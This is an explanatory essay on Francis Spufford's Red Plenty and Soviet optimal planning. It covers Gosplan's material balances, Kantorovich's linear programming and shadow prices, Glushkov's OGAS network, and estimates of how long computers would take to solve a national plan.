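# Red Plenty, Soviet optimal planning, and whether AI could plan an economy

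## The book and the economy it describes

*Red Plenty* (2010), by the English writer Francis Spufford, is about the Soviet economy of the 1950s and 1960s and the mathematicians, economists and computer scientists who hoped to run it by calculation. The Soviet state owned the factories, and its officials decided what each factory made and who received it. Spufford traces the rise and fall of the hope that such an economy might soon make its citizens richer than Americans. For a few years around 1960, many people inside the country, and some nervous ones outside it, thought this could happen.

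In 2012 the academic blog Crooked Timber held an online seminar on the book. In a 2020 post in the blog's *Red Plenty Seminar* archive, Henry Farrell, who ran the seminar, recalled that an essay in *The Economist* had drawn on both the book and the seminar. The essay was about whether an old dispute over socialist planning helps explain current fights about democracy, autocracy, markets and machine learning.

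### Real people, invented people and fifty pages of notes

*Red Plenty* has eighteen chapters in six parts, and each part opens with a short historical essay in italics. Each chapter is close to a self-contained short story and is told from one person's point of view. Yee (2012) counts thirteen of these people. In the endnotes, which run to 53 pages according to Russia in Fiction's review, Spufford explains what he found in his sources and what he made up.

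The book's cast list marks real people with asterisks. They include Leonid Kantorovich, the mathematician who invented linear programming (a method for finding the best plan within given limits); Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader until 1964; the economist Vasily Nemchinov; the computer designer Sergei Lebedev; the songwriter Sasha Galich; and Alexei Kosygin, who took charge of economic reform after Khrushchev lost power. Two other important characters represent real people under different names. According to the blogger Harrowell, the ambitious young economist Emil Shaidullin roughly represents Abel Aganbegyan, later an adviser to Gorbachev, and the biologist Zoya Vaynshteyn represents the geneticist Raissa Berg. Spufford invented most of the rest, including the student Galina, the young Party man Volodya, the planner Maksim Mokhov and the black-market fixer Chekuskin.

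The early chapters are full of confidence. Kantorovich has his great idea on a crowded Leningrad tram in 1938. In a September 1959 speech quoted in Foster's *Book Review*, Khrushchev told a crowd that the dreams of the old fairytales were coming true "by man's own hands". The confidence peaks at a midsummer party in 1962 at Akademgorodok, the new science city in Siberia, where researchers discuss better prices and openly say things Zoya has only heard whispered in kitchens.

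The next chapter is about Novocherkassk. One planning body raised food prices and another raised production quotas at the city's locomotive works, and both decisions took effect on the same day in 1962. The workers protested, and troops killed 26 people and wounded 87. The events are real, and the Soviet press kept quiet about them for thirty years.

The book then turns to the ordinary working of the economy. The managers of a plant that makes viscose, an artificial fiber, cannot meet their target with the machine they have, so they wreck it, hoping to get the improved model. They get another of the old kind, because the rules reward the machine builder for weight and the better machine is lighter. Khrushchev's colleagues depose him, and he is last seen bored in retirement. Shaidullin learns that the government will drop the part of the reform he cares about, calculated prices. He protests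 to Kosygin, who does not follow the argument but knows what price rises led to in Novocherkassk. By 1968 the authorities are driving Zoya out of Akademgorodok.

### How Gosplan balanced a plan

Mokhov works at Gosplan, the state planning committee, in a room with hundreds of folders, one for each commodity he is responsible for. The folders hold material balances, which are two-sided sheets. The planner lists a material's sources on one side (factory output, imports and stocks) and its uses on the other (supplies for other factories, construction, exports, households and the army). If the two totals don't match, the planner changes figures until they do. Gosplan drew up such balances for 1,943 key items in 1973, according to P2P Foundation's *Material Balance Planning in the Central Planning System of the Soviet Union*.

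The problem is that the uses on one sheet depend on the outputs on others. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) borrows an example from the economist Alec Nove in which the planners decide to expand the oil industry in Siberia and immediately need more machinery, equipment and roads, each of which needs inputs of its own. To take a simpler case with two goods and invented numbers, suppose a ton of oil takes 0.2 tons of steel, for pipes and rigs, and a ton of steel takes one ton of oil, for fuel. The planners want 100 more tons of oil for the rest of the economy.

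Planners who order an extra 100 tons of oil must also order the 20 tons of steel needed to produce it. But making that steel uses 20 tons of oil, so they have to order 20 more tons of oil, which takes 4 more tons of steel, which takes 4 more tons of oil, and so on in shrinking steps. If x is the total increase in oil and y the total increase in steel, then x = 100 + y and y = 0.2x, which gives x = 125 and y = 25. If the planners stop after the first step, the steelworks use 20 of the 100 extra tons of oil, leaving 80 for everyone else.

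A planner can balance two goods with pencil and paper, but 1,943 goods require 1,943 equations. Solving them by the textbook method of elimination takes some 2.4 billion multiplications, about a third of the cube of the number of goods. Gosplan's staff worked by hand into the 1960s, so they took shortcuts, which a data scientist describes in the blog post *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016). They usually corrected the targets of a product's direct suppliers and left the suppliers' suppliers alone. They often planned only the 10,000 or so most important commodities, out of hundreds of thousands, and a factory could stand idle because it lacked something nobody had planned. They also grouped goods together. Steel tubes came in thousands of types, but the planners balanced a few broad classes by the ton. Making thick tubes was the fastest way to meet a tonnage target, so thin ones were always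 short.

Managers also distorted the figures on the sheets. As Linz explains in *Material Balances*, they expected high targets, so they ordered more supplies than they needed and reported less capacity than they had. When a shortage appeared anyway, the planners didn't change the price but cut deliveries to low-priority industries, mostly those that made consumer goods. In *Red Plenty*, Chekuskin deals with many of the remaining shortages. In return for favors, he finds factories the parts that the plan has failed to send them.

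### The calculation debate

By then, economists had been arguing for forty years about whether an economy could work this way at all, a dispute they call the socialist calculation debate.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate over socialist planning in 1920. He allowed that a socialist state might let people buy bread and shoes in shops, and so might learn what they wanted. His objection concerned capital goods, the machines, mills and ore used to make other things. If the state owns all of them, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. A planner deciding whether to build a railway can list the steel, labor and coal it would need, but has no common unit for adding them up and comparing the total with the coal and labor the railway would save. Even a planner who knew exactly what people wanted would have no way to find the least wasteful means of providing it.

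Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, answered in the 1930s that prices don't have to come from a market. In his scheme, a planning board announces a price for every capital good. Managers must treat those prices as fixed, use the cheapest mix of inputs, and expand output until the cost of one more unit equals its price. The board then raises the price of any good that is running out and lowers the price of any that is piling up, repeating this until shortages and surpluses disappear. Because it finds prices by trial and error, much as a market does, it doesn't need to solve a giant system of equations. Gosplan never worked this way, since it adjusted quantities and left prices unchanged.

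Friedrich Hayek, Mises's younger colleague, shifted the argument from prices to knowledge. In reply to Lange, he wrote that a board that revises its prices only now and then, and for broad classes of goods, will always be behind events. In a 1945 essay he argued further that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people: the shipper who knows of a half-empty boat, the foreman who knows which machine can take another hour. Much of this knowledge has never been written down, and some of it can't be. Market prices let these people adjust to one another without any of them seeing the whole economy. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economize, without needing to know why it is scarce.

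Lange returned to the subject in an essay on the computer and the market, published in 1967, after his death. He now thought trial and error was old-fashioned, since a computer could solve the equations in a second. Spufford includes a version of this thought in the book. In the passage as Foster quotes it, Lange calls the market "a primitive pre-electronic calculator". Computing speed is a good answer to the objection that the calculations would take too long, but it does much less to answer Hayek. He asked how anyone at the center would learn figures like the 0.2 and 1 that were simply given in the oil and steel example, or notice when they changed. Soviet managers had strong reasons to misreport them.

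Harrowell points out that Hayek's argument made less impression at the time than the practical one about the volume of arithmetic, and that people credited the Austrians with winning the debate only after the Soviet economy had visibly stalled. That would explain why computers raised such hopes around 1960, because they seemed to remove the objection that most people took seriously. The economist John Quiggin, who believed in central planning as a young man, wrote in the seminar that Hayek and Mises on the whole got the better of the debate, though he did not adopt their free-market politics.

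### The seminar and the argument about fiction

The seminar ran from late May to mid-June 2012. In *Red Plenty Seminar*, Farrell (2012) introduced seven guests: Carl Caldwell, a historian of East German planning; Antoaneta Dimitrova, who works on public administration; the novelists Felix Gilman and Kim Stanley Robinson; the critic George Scialabba; the former union organizer Rich Yeselson; and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. Six of the blog's regular writers, including Farrell and Quiggin, joined them. Shalizi's essay on whether any computer could find the best plan became the best-known piece of the set. One of the first commenters remarked that the seminar did not include a historian of the Soviet Union.

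Part of the discussion was about whether *Red Plenty* is a novel. Spufford opens it with the words "This is not a novel" because, he says, he has too much to explain. Robinson (2012), in *Red Plenty is a Novel*, disagreed. He wrote that there is always too much to explain and that novels have always found room for it; if *Moby Dick* and *War and Peace* are novels, so is this. Spufford cheerfully conceded in *Response Part 2* (2012) ("Alright, it's a novel"), but was doubting it again in *I Wanted Both* (2013). He thought that the fortunes of an idea shape the book, whereas the characters' lives would shape a proper novel.

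Caldwell and Hardiman disagreed about whether the book leaves room for hope. The book ends with the question of whether things can ever be otherwise, which Caldwell (2012), in *On Narrating a System*, found out of place because of the notes. In the scene between Shaidullin and Kosygin, the reader might wonder who is right, but a note at the back explains that Kosygin's reply mixed shrewd realism with self-interest and incomprehension. Caldwell argued that behind every scene is a historian who knows how everything ends, and that this removes the hope. Niamh Hardiman, who signed her post niamh (2012), drew the opposite conclusion in *Life, fate and irony*. She argued that although we know how things end for the characters, they don't, so their stories stay open while we are inside them.

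Hardiman's reading was the one Spufford had hoped for. In the third part of his reply, *Response* (Spufford, 2012), he wrote that most readers would regard the Soviet story as closed. He had therefore stated the facts flatly, as a backdrop, to leave room for the characters' expectations. He declined to judge whether this had worked. He added that the book's history and fiction were "equally rhetorical", since real historians argue over their facts and he had presented his as settled.

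Chris Williams, a commenter who had invited Spufford to speak to his history department, objected to that last remark, and his objection matters most for anyone who wants to cite the book. Readers can check the notes against the texts they point to, which they can't do with a scene, however well Spufford imagined it.

### The book as evidence

Spufford acknowledges that he does not speak or read Russian, never lived in the country, and worked from English-language sources. Historians usually select from a mass of material, but Spufford says that his book contains nearly everything he found, and that he often went looking for a fact because the story needed one. He compares the book to the artificial lake beside Akademgorodok, which is as wide as a small sea but "only a few feet deep". Readers can therefore learn from it that something happened, but they can learn little about how often it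 did.

Spufford also changed some dates and details. He put a computer working on Moscow's potato deliveries in 1961, though it belongs to 1966. Liberty Fund's *Francis Spufford's Red Plenty and the Question of Historical Fiction* mentions that a budget crisis he set in 1963 follows rules introduced two years later. He also invented the stone giants on the front of the Academy of Sciences in Moscow, and Frug (2012), in *Remarks on Red Plenty by Francis Spufford*, quotes the note in which he admits this with some pleasure. These changes do little harm to a reader who checks the notes at the back, because Spufford acknowledges them there. The novelist Adam Roberts, reviewing the book for Strange Horizons, wished it had no notes, for the sake of the fiction, but without them it would be nearly useless as evidence.

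The book's larger picture has some outside support. Caldwell does not quite believe in Chekuskin as a single person, but he recognizes in him the stories that the economist Joseph Berliner collected from interviews with Soviet managers who had defected. In a comment under Hardiman's post, Caldwell also said that he began his own research on East Germany determined to avoid Cold War clichés, then found that East German experts had made all the Western criticisms themselves in the 1950s. Another commenter, Neville Morley, made the fair complaint that the people who defend the system in *Red Plenty* are mostly stupid or out for personal gain, so a reader learns little about why an intelligent person might have thought it worth defending as it stood.

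The safest way to use the book, then, is to read a scene as showing how a mechanism could work and to check the note for evidence that it did. Many readers skip that step. The Slate Star Codex review, *Book Review* (2014), retells the viscose story as a story about a tire factory. It admits uncertainty about which of the stories are true, but still concludes from them that the Soviet economy's main fault was bad allocation. That conclusion may well be right, but it needs independent evidence. The post *Optimizing things in the USSR* provides only some, since it draws heavily on *Red Plenty* itself, along with a scholarly book from 1973. Even a perfect history could report little about the results of the reform that Kantorovich and his allies wanted because, as Spufford says, Soviet officials applied it only in the most truncated form.

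## Kantorovich's prices and Glushkov's network

When Gosplan's material balances added up, the planners knew their plan was workable. As P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* points out, they still had no way to tell whether it was good, let alone the best. Leonid Kantorovich found a method for finding the best plan while working on a problem about plywood.

### The plywood problem

Engineers from the Plywood Trust brought Kantorovich the problem in 1938, when he was 26 and already a professor of mathematics in Leningrad. They had eight machines for peeling five kinds of wood, according to Gardner's *L. V. Kantorovich* (1990). Each machine was faster with some woods than with others, and the engineers wanted as much peeled wood as possible, with the five kinds in fixed proportions. The standard method of calculus didn't help, because it needs smooth curves and this problem has only straight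 lines and corners. He worked out a general method and published it in 1939, in a pamphlet with a print run of a thousand copies.

Mathematicians now call this kind of problem a linear program. The goal is to maximize a weighted sum of quantities, subject to limits that are also weighted sums. "Linear" means that twice the machine time always gives twice the output. The formula for scoring a plan is called the objective function.

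A workshop with two machines and invented numbers is enough to show how the method works. In an hour, machine A can make 10 of product P or 20 of product Q, and machine B can make 30 P or 30 Q. Either machine can also divide its hour between the two. One P and one Q form a set, and only complete sets count. If A spends a share *a* of its hour on P and B spends a share *b*, the problem is to make the number of sets, *s*, as large as possible while

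*s* ≤ 10*a* + 30*b* (there must be enough P), and

*s* ≤ 20(1 − *a*) + 30(1 − *b*) (there must be enough Q),

with *a* and *b* between 0 and 1.

If each machine makes whole sets alone, A spends two-thirds of its hour on P and makes 6.7 sets, B spends half its hour on P and makes 15, and the total is 21.7. But A gives up two Qs for every P it makes, while B gives up only one. A should therefore make only Q, producing 20. B then spends 5/6 of the hour on P and the rest on Q, making 25 P and 5 Q. Together they make 25 sets, 15 percent more than when each works alone.

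Kantorovich's method also gives a way to prove that no plan can beat 25 sets. He gave each good a number, which he called a resolving multiplier and economists now call a shadow price. The shadow price of a scarce resource is how much the best attainable score would rise with one more unit of it. Here the shadow prices are half a set each for a P and a Q, 10 sets for an hour of A and 15 sets for an hour of B.

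The figure for A is easy to check. Six more minutes of A give two more Qs. B can then move two minutes from Q to P, which costs one Q and gains one P, so the workshop ends up with one more set. One set for a tenth of an hour is 10 sets an hour. (The rate holds only for small changes. A whole extra hour of A would add only about 8.3 sets, because after half an hour B would be making nothing but P, and A would have to start making some P itself.)

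Pricing the goods at half a set apiece proves that the two machines can't make enough for 26 sets. A's most valuable output in an hour is 20 Qs, worth 10 sets. B can make goods worth at most 15 sets. Their combined output is therefore worth at most 25 sets, whatever they make.

The prices can also replace some orders. Suppose A's manager receives only the prices and an instruction to earn as much as possible. Ten Ps would earn 5 and twenty Qs would earn 10, so the manager chooses Q, as the best plan requires, without knowing anything about B. But B earns 15 from any mixture, so its manager has no reason to spend exactly 5/6 of the hour on P. If B makes only Q, the workshop ends the hour with fifty Qs and no sets. Somebody therefore has to give B a quantity as well as the prices.

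### From the workshop to the country

Kantorovich soon proposed applying the same method to the whole economy. Planners would collect data on the country's resources and production methods, compute the best plan and its shadow prices, set actual prices to match, and let firms maximize profit. A director who hoarded a scarce machine would have to pay a price that reflected what the rest of the country was losing. Kantorovich thus proposed to calculate the prices that Lange's planning board had to find by trial and error.

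*In the service of plenty* (Boldyrev and Düppe, 2020) reconstructs how the authorities responded to Kantorovich's proposals. He wrote them up in 1942, and his friend Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician with good political standing, sent them to Gosplan. Kantorovich recalled the statistician Boris Yastremskii telling him at a meeting that "the fascist Pareto", the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, also talked about optimum. In 1944 Vladimir Starovsky, the head of Gosplan's statistical agency, wrote that the proposals could not be used in practice. Kantorovich became depressed, gave up economics for a time, and went on to do calculations for the atomic bomb.

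Even small successes could be dangerous for Kantorovich. A Leningrad railcar plant used his method to cut sheet metal and, according to Gardner, halved its scrap. Steel plants in the region depended on that scrap, and Party officials summoned Kantorovich to answer for sabotage. The military intervened to protect him because it needed him. In NeMoskva's (2026) version, the plant raised its use of metal by 4 percent, nearly lost its bonus for missing its scrap target, and then received an order to improve by another 4 percent, which would have meant using 101 percent of the metal. The two versions roughly agree on the reduction in scrap, since a rise in metal use from 93 to 97 percent would cut scrap from 7 percent to 3, somewhat more than half.

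Kantorovich tried again after Stalin's death. In July 1954 an ally at Leningrad University wrote to the premier, Georgy Malenkov, promising that the methods would raise national output by at least 50 to 70 percent, though nobody had serious evidence for that figure. Starovsky and a Gosplan colleague objected that the prices conflicted with Marx, and that calculating them for a whole country would take more information and computing power than anyone had. They did accept the method for transport and for cutting materials, at the level of a province or an industry. Soviet officials allowed roughly these uses over the next thirty years.

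### Squaring the prices with Marx

Kantorovich's scheme conflicted with Marx's labor theory of value, which Soviet economists held. The theory says that a good's value comes from the labor society needs to make it, but in Kantorovich's scheme an hour of machine time, land and ore each have their own price. To an orthodox Marxist, these prices looked like the capitalist's profit and the landlord's rent under another name.

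Kantorovich presented his prices as compatible with Marx's labor theory of value, which he never attacked. He called them "objectively determined valuations" and argued that Marx's "socially necessary" labor should mean the labor needed under the best plan, which only a socialist country could work out. In an appendix to his main book, *The Best Use of Economic Resources*, he offered a proof that his valuations are proportional to the labor each good requires in that plan.

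Cosma Shalizi examined this proof in a note to his seminar essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), and found that it doesn't depend on anything special about labor. Kantorovich lists the inputs to production and proves the result for the first one, but the order is arbitrary, so the same argument would support a water or electricity theory of value. In the workshop above, one more set takes six more minutes of A or four more minutes of B, and P and Q have equal value whether measured in A's time or B's. This would support a machine-A or machine-B theory of value equally well. Shalizi found it hard to believe that such a good mathematician had missed the point, and suspected that the passage was ideological cover, though he said he had no positive evidence that Kantorovich was insincere.

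Spufford was delighted by this. He had made his fictional Kantorovich a believer with little evidence to guide him. Now he concluded that the real Kantorovich's denial that his system resembled a market "must have been knowingly opportunistic".

That conclusion goes a little too far. A weak proof is good evidence that Kantorovich would put his work into Marxist language to get it past his critics, but poor evidence that he wanted a market economy, since he could have found the labor theory a nuisance and still believed in planning. He described the disguise more directly in a recollection that Boldyrev and Düppe quote, saying that he had felt forced to explain his multipliers in the margin of an appendix and "in the language of Aesop", a Russian expression for veiled writing. Even his fellow economist Aron Katsenelinboigen, who knew him, could not tell when Kantorovich defended the labor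 theory as a tactic and when he meant it.

The defense took years to work. Kantorovich wrote an article reconciling his prices with labor value in 1943, and one journal rejected it in 1945. A second journal had it in proofs in the late 1950s, but the proofs were destroyed at least twice before a shortened version appeared. His book, mostly finished during the war, came out in 1959. The following April, more than six hundred people attended a conference on mathematics in economics, where Kantorovich remarked that once the water had been squeezed out of some economists' work, a computer would find nothing left. He shared the Lenin Prize, the highest Soviet civilian honor, in 1965 and the Nobel Prize in economics ten years later.

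### Glushkov's network

The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov wanted instead to give the planners the information they lacked and let them run the economy directly. His scheme, known by its Russian initials, OGAS, came at a good moment. Soviet philosophers had once denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication, as an American pseudo-science. But by October 1961, according to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, scientists were publishing a collection called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, in time for a Party congress.

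Glushkov proposed OGAS in 1962. According to Longterm Wiki, it had three layers: a center in Moscow, 200 regional centers, and 20,000 local terminals. Factories would report output, stocks and deliveries as events happened, and instructions would come back down. Electronic payments would eventually replace money. Glushkov later put the cost at no less than 20 billion rubles over fifteen years, and recalled telling Kosygin that the job would be harder than the space and atomic programs combined.

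In *Glushkov and His Ideas*, a sympathetic account, Pikhorovich (2022) objects to the common description of OGAS as a Soviet internet, because the network was only a means to Glushkov's aim of changing how the country planned. The correction is fair and helps explain the opposition. A ministry might have tolerated faster communications, but OGAS would have let Moscow see its factories' figures directly. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* lists the ministries, the Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan itself among the opponents. In 1970 the leadership refused to pay for the full scheme. Only separate computer systems survived, many of them belonging to the ministries.

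The novel gives a different reason for dismissing Glushkov. Its reformers recall "a beautiful paper" whose author treated the Soviet economy as a system with fifty million variables and five million constraints, and calculated that the best available machine would need about a hundred million years to run the program. The passage names neither the paper nor its author. Similar estimates did circulate. Alec Nove, for instance, quotes a Soviet economist who thought the world's whole population would need millions of years to solve the equations for a plan of Ukraine alone.

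The novel's number is at least reasonable. Solving five million equations once, by elimination, takes about 42 billion billion multiplications. Fast Soviet computers of around 1960 did 10,000 to 20,000 operations a second, so they would have needed between 65 and 130 million years. The figure may or may not have been calculated this way, and finding the best plan would take longer than solving the equations once.

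The reformers in the novel are pleased to conclude that their own scheme, with its calculated prices, is now the only one left. But Shalizi points out that nobody knows a way to compute the best prices that is easier than computing the best plan. So if the hundred million years of computing time ruled out Glushkov's computer, it also ruled out a full set of Kantorovich's prices.

### Why officials took only pieces

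In *Red Plenty*, Kosygin rejects calculated prices in a conversation with Shaidullin about a real reform. In that reform, introduced in 1965, Kosygin's government cut the number of targets it set for each firm, judged managers more by sales and profit, and began to charge firms for their capital. But officials still set prices, mostly by adding a markup to average cost. The reform also brought back the industrial ministries that Khrushchev had abolished, and these ministries had the most to lose from OGAS.

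This was half of Kantorovich's scheme, and using only half can be worse than using none of it. Suppose a price committee values P at 0.6 and Q at 0.4, and tells both managers in the workshop to maximize profit. A still makes 20 Qs, but B now makes 30 Ps and no Qs. The result is 20 sets and ten useless Ps, fewer sets than the two machines made without coordination. If the committee instead sets the price of Q too high, both machines make Q and there are no sets. Kosygin still had a reason to keep control of prices. He remembered Novocherkassk, and correct prices would have made some everyday goods more expensive.

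Mathematicians had more success inside single industries. Drawing on Michael Ellman's 1973 book on Soviet planning, *Optimizing things in the USSR* describes their work on steel, where 60,000 customers wanted 10,000 kinds of product from 500 producers. This problem suits linear programming well, since a program could assign each order to the plant best able to fill it while accounting for transport costs. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), a follow-up to his essay, Shalizi stressed that such planning is entirely possible with good data, a clear objective and a limited problem.

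How much it helped is less certain. The post credits the planners with modest gains. Boldyrev and Düppe find it unclear whether the steel industry used the programming model satisfactorily, or whether the model did much for productivity. When the calculations showed that certain cement plants were too inefficient or too far from their customers, officials kept them open anyway. Because administrators had set the prices used in the calculations, the planners were often minimizing a cost that meant very little.

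Boldyrev and Düppe think that ideology weighed heavily on Kantorovich's career, and the destroyed proofs and the fight over his Lenin Prize support this view. Katsenelinboigen spent fifteen years helping to develop these methods and then emigrated. In his later book, *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* (1986), he did not consider Marxism a serious obstacle to the methods themselves. He thought the leaders were cynical and could find a line of Marx or Lenin to justify nearly anything. Mathematics attracted them because it seemed to offer a more efficient economy without the loss of power that markets would have required.

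The dates support Katsenelinboigen's view. By 1965 Kantorovich had his prize, and the Academy of Sciences had a large new institute for mathematical economics in Moscow. By Katsenelinboigen's estimate, the country eventually trained about 100 people to its highest doctorate in the field and 1,000 to the degree below. Yet the economy hardly changed. Gosplan set up a department for mathematical methods in the early 1960s and demoted it to a subdepartment about ten years later. Gosplan's journal ran ten articles on the subject in 1972 and two in 1979, then dropped the heading. Kantorovich complained that the number of industries using such calculations fell by half between the five-year plans of the late 1970s and the early 1980s.

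Historians of the network also emphasize institutions more than doctrine. Slava Gerovitch, in the article abstracted in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, follows the proposals through a maze of Party and government agencies that debated and revised them. Peters argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* that the Americans built ARPANET with well-managed state subsidies and cooperation among researchers while Soviet agencies competed with one another, the reverse of the usual Cold War contrast.

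Compared with these accounts, the novel makes the defeat too sudden and its hero too innocent. Officials honored and funded optimal planning but kept it away from anything important, and no single meeting ended it. Boldyrev and Düppe also describe Kantorovich as skilled at dealing with officials. In 1956 two eminent scientists signed a letter asking the authorities to publish his work, hold a conference and set up research and teaching in the field. Kantorovich had probably written the letter himself, and within a few years he had most of what it asked for. According to his son-in-law, he thought the Moscow institute's hopes of programming the whole country were exaggerated.

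Spufford argues that the Soviet case doesn't tell us much about whether optimal planning is feasible, because the reformers' ideas never got a foothold. He is right on the narrow question of computation, since the Soviet Union never tested what would happen if an economy ran on shadow prices.

He is less right about politics. Optimal planning needs a government strong enough to impose the calculated prices and willing to follow them even when that means closing a cement plant or making meat more expensive. The Soviet government was strong enough but not willing. *Communist planning versus rationality* (Kovács 2022) describes a similar rise and fall across Eastern Europe and China, which suggests the Soviet case wasn't an accident. All of these were one-party states, so the pattern may not extend to a democracy, where voters who dislike a price can remove the people who set it, though it isn't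 obvious that this would make calculated prices easier to keep.

Spufford himself says in the same reply that calculating the prices would have required the impossibly complete information that Gosplan had failed for decades to gather. Gardner adds that Kantorovich's school never solved the information problems of Soviet planning. The reformers could see this difficulty without trying their scheme, because Gosplan already faced it every year with a simpler one.

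## Whether a national plan can be computed

Even if every Soviet factory had sent Gosplan honest figures and everyone had agreed on what the plan was for, the planners would still have had to calculate it. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, Shalizi assumed both conditions for the sake of argument and estimated that a modern computer would take about a thousand years to find the best plan.

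### The thousand years

Computer scientists judge a method by how fast its number of arithmetic steps grows as the problem gets bigger. In 2012 the best guarantee for linear programming came from interior-point methods, which approach the best plan through the middle of the range of workable plans instead of along its edge. The number of steps they need is at most proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/*ε*).

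Here *n* is the number of variables, the quantities the planner has to choose, and *m* is the number of constraints, such as the limits on ore and machine time. *ε* is the error the planner will tolerate, both in the plan's score and in how far the plan may exceed a limit. If *m* grows in proportion to *n*, the expression grows like *n*^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

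Alec Nove put the number of distinct Soviet products in 1983 at 12 million, counting each type of ball bearing and each size of brown shoe separately. Commercial software in 2012 could solve a linear program with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop machine, which Shalizi generously reduced to one second. But the plan needs a separate variable for each good in each place, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. With a thousand places, there would be 12 billion variables, and the solving time would rise from one second to 30 billion seconds.

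He thought a thousand was conservative and that the true factor might be closer to a million. Choosing how much of each good to ship between every pair of a thousand places would alone give a factor of a million. If computers kept doubling in speed at their old rate, getting the solution time back to one second would take half a century for the thousandfold problem and just over a century for the millionfold one.

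### Prices, approximations and pieces

Computing only the shadow prices, as the reformers in the novel hoped to do, is no easier, because the prices are the solution to a second linear program built from the same table of figures. In the workshop with two machines, the first program maximizes the number of sets. The second minimizes the combined price of an hour on each machine, given that a set is worth 1 and neither machine can make goods in an hour worth more than the price of that hour. Both give 25. Shalizi allowed that somebody might find a shortcut to the prices alone, but said its advocates would have to produce it.

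Accepting a rougher plan doesn't help much either, because the computing time is proportional to the logarithm of 1/*ε*. Tolerating an error of one part in ten instead of one part in a million cuts the logarithm from 6 to 1, and the computing time from a thousand years to about 170.

The plan would be far easier to compute if the problem could be split into independent pieces. A thousand separate problems of 12 million variables would take a second each. But an economy can't be divided that way, if only because every industry draws on the same supply of labor. The planners could ignore the connections and give each piece to its own computer, but Shalizi argued that each computer would then behave very much like a firm, and the mismatches between them would look very much like what Marxists call the anarchy of the market. Letting the computers trade with one another would remove the worst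 mismatches, but it would also bring back the market.

Shalizi found some encouragement for markets in a paper by Rob Axtell, which showed that people trading in pairs come within *ε* of a set of equilibrium prices in a time proportional to *n*² × log(1/*ε*). On Shalizi's scale, the thousandfold problem would then take 12 days, far less than with any central method he knew of. But the prices depend on who trades with whom first, so the traders may settle on a worse outcome than a central calculation would find. The comparison also favors the traders because they are swapping goods that already exist, while a planner has to decide what to make.

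### A measured second and a worst-case exponent

The weak step in Shalizi's argument is the extrapolation from one second to a thousand years. He based the one-second figure on real software, but he took the exponent from a guarantee that has to cover every possible linear program. Applied to the smaller problem, the same guarantee allows (12 million)^3.5 steps, or about 6 × 10^24, before counting the constraints or the error. A desktop doing a trillion steps a second would need 190,000 years for that, but the software took a few minutes. The guarantee was too pessimistic by a factor of more than ten billion at the size where Shalizi had a measurement, so there is little reason to trust it to predict how solving time grows for larger problems.

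The simplex method, the oldest way of solving linear programs, has the same gap between proof and practice. It moves from corner to corner of the set of workable plans, and engineers relied on it for decades before anyone could explain why it was fast. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng gave an explanation in 2001, but according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), their bound on its running time included a term raised to the power of 30. That term would allow a problem a thousand times larger to take 10^90 times as long.

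How much the exponent matters is easy to see if the 12-million-variable problem takes one second and only the growth rate changes:

| Exponent | A thousand times more variables | A million times more variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 2 | 12 days | 32,000 years |
| 2.25 | 2 months | 1 million years |
| 2.37 | 5 months | 5 million years |
| 3.5 | 1,000 years | 32 trillion years |

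So the thousandfold plan is infeasible to compute only if the exponent is near the top of Shalizi's range. The millionfold plan is infeasible with almost any exponent well above 1.

In the comments under the essay, Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who has long argued for planning by computer, gave the sparsity of economic data as a reason to expect a low exponent. A coat needs cloth, thread and buttons, but no ball bearings. For 12 million products, a full table of how much of each is used to make each of the others would have 144 trillion entries. If each product needs, say, a hundred others directly, only 1.2 billion of them would be above zero.

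Shalizi considered whether economic problems might have one special structure, separability, in which the pieces have nothing to do with each other. Sparsity is a much weaker condition, because everything can still be connected to everything else as long as most of the connections are indirect. Labor is hardly an obstacle, since it adds one entry per product.

A computer can take advantage of this by balancing the plan in rounds of shrinking corrections, as in the oil and steel example. Each round takes one multiplication for every nonzero entry. For 12 billion variables with a hundred inputs each, that is 1.2 trillion multiplications a round. If every round halves the remaining imbalance, twenty rounds shrink it to a millionth. A machine doing only a billion multiplications a second would finish those rounds in under seven hours.

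That would have been very useful to Gosplan, but it only balances a plan after somebody has chosen the final outputs. Finding the best plan means comparing different ways of making things, and sparsity helps with this but doesn't guarantee anything.

### Solvers and algorithms since 2012

First-order methods are the solvers that make the most of sparsity. They start with a trial plan and trial prices. In each round the computer raises the price of whatever the plan uses too much of, lowers the price of whatever is left over, and shifts the plan toward activities that are profitable at the new prices. This is close to what Lange wanted his planning board to do, except that the computer makes the adjustments before anything is built or shipped. Each round is again one pass through the entries above zero, which graphics chips can divide among thousands of small processors. These methods also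 reach rough answers much sooner than precise ones, so the approximation that Shalizi ruled out is worth having.

David Applegate and colleagues (2025) tested PDLP, Google's solver of this kind, on eleven problems with between 125 million and 6.3 billion nonzero entries. Running on a single machine, it came within 1 percent of the best score on eight of them in six days or less. A plan with 12 billion variables and ten nonzero entries for each would have 120 billion entries, about 19 times as many as the largest of those problems. With a hundred for each variable, it would have about 190 times as many.

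On those figures, computing the plan that Shalizi expected to take a thousand years looks like a large engineering project today. This is an estimate, and the three problems that PDLP didn't finish show that the number of rounds can grow too large. Planning shipments between every pair of places as well would make the problem a thousand times larger, and nothing in these results suggests that anyone could solve it.

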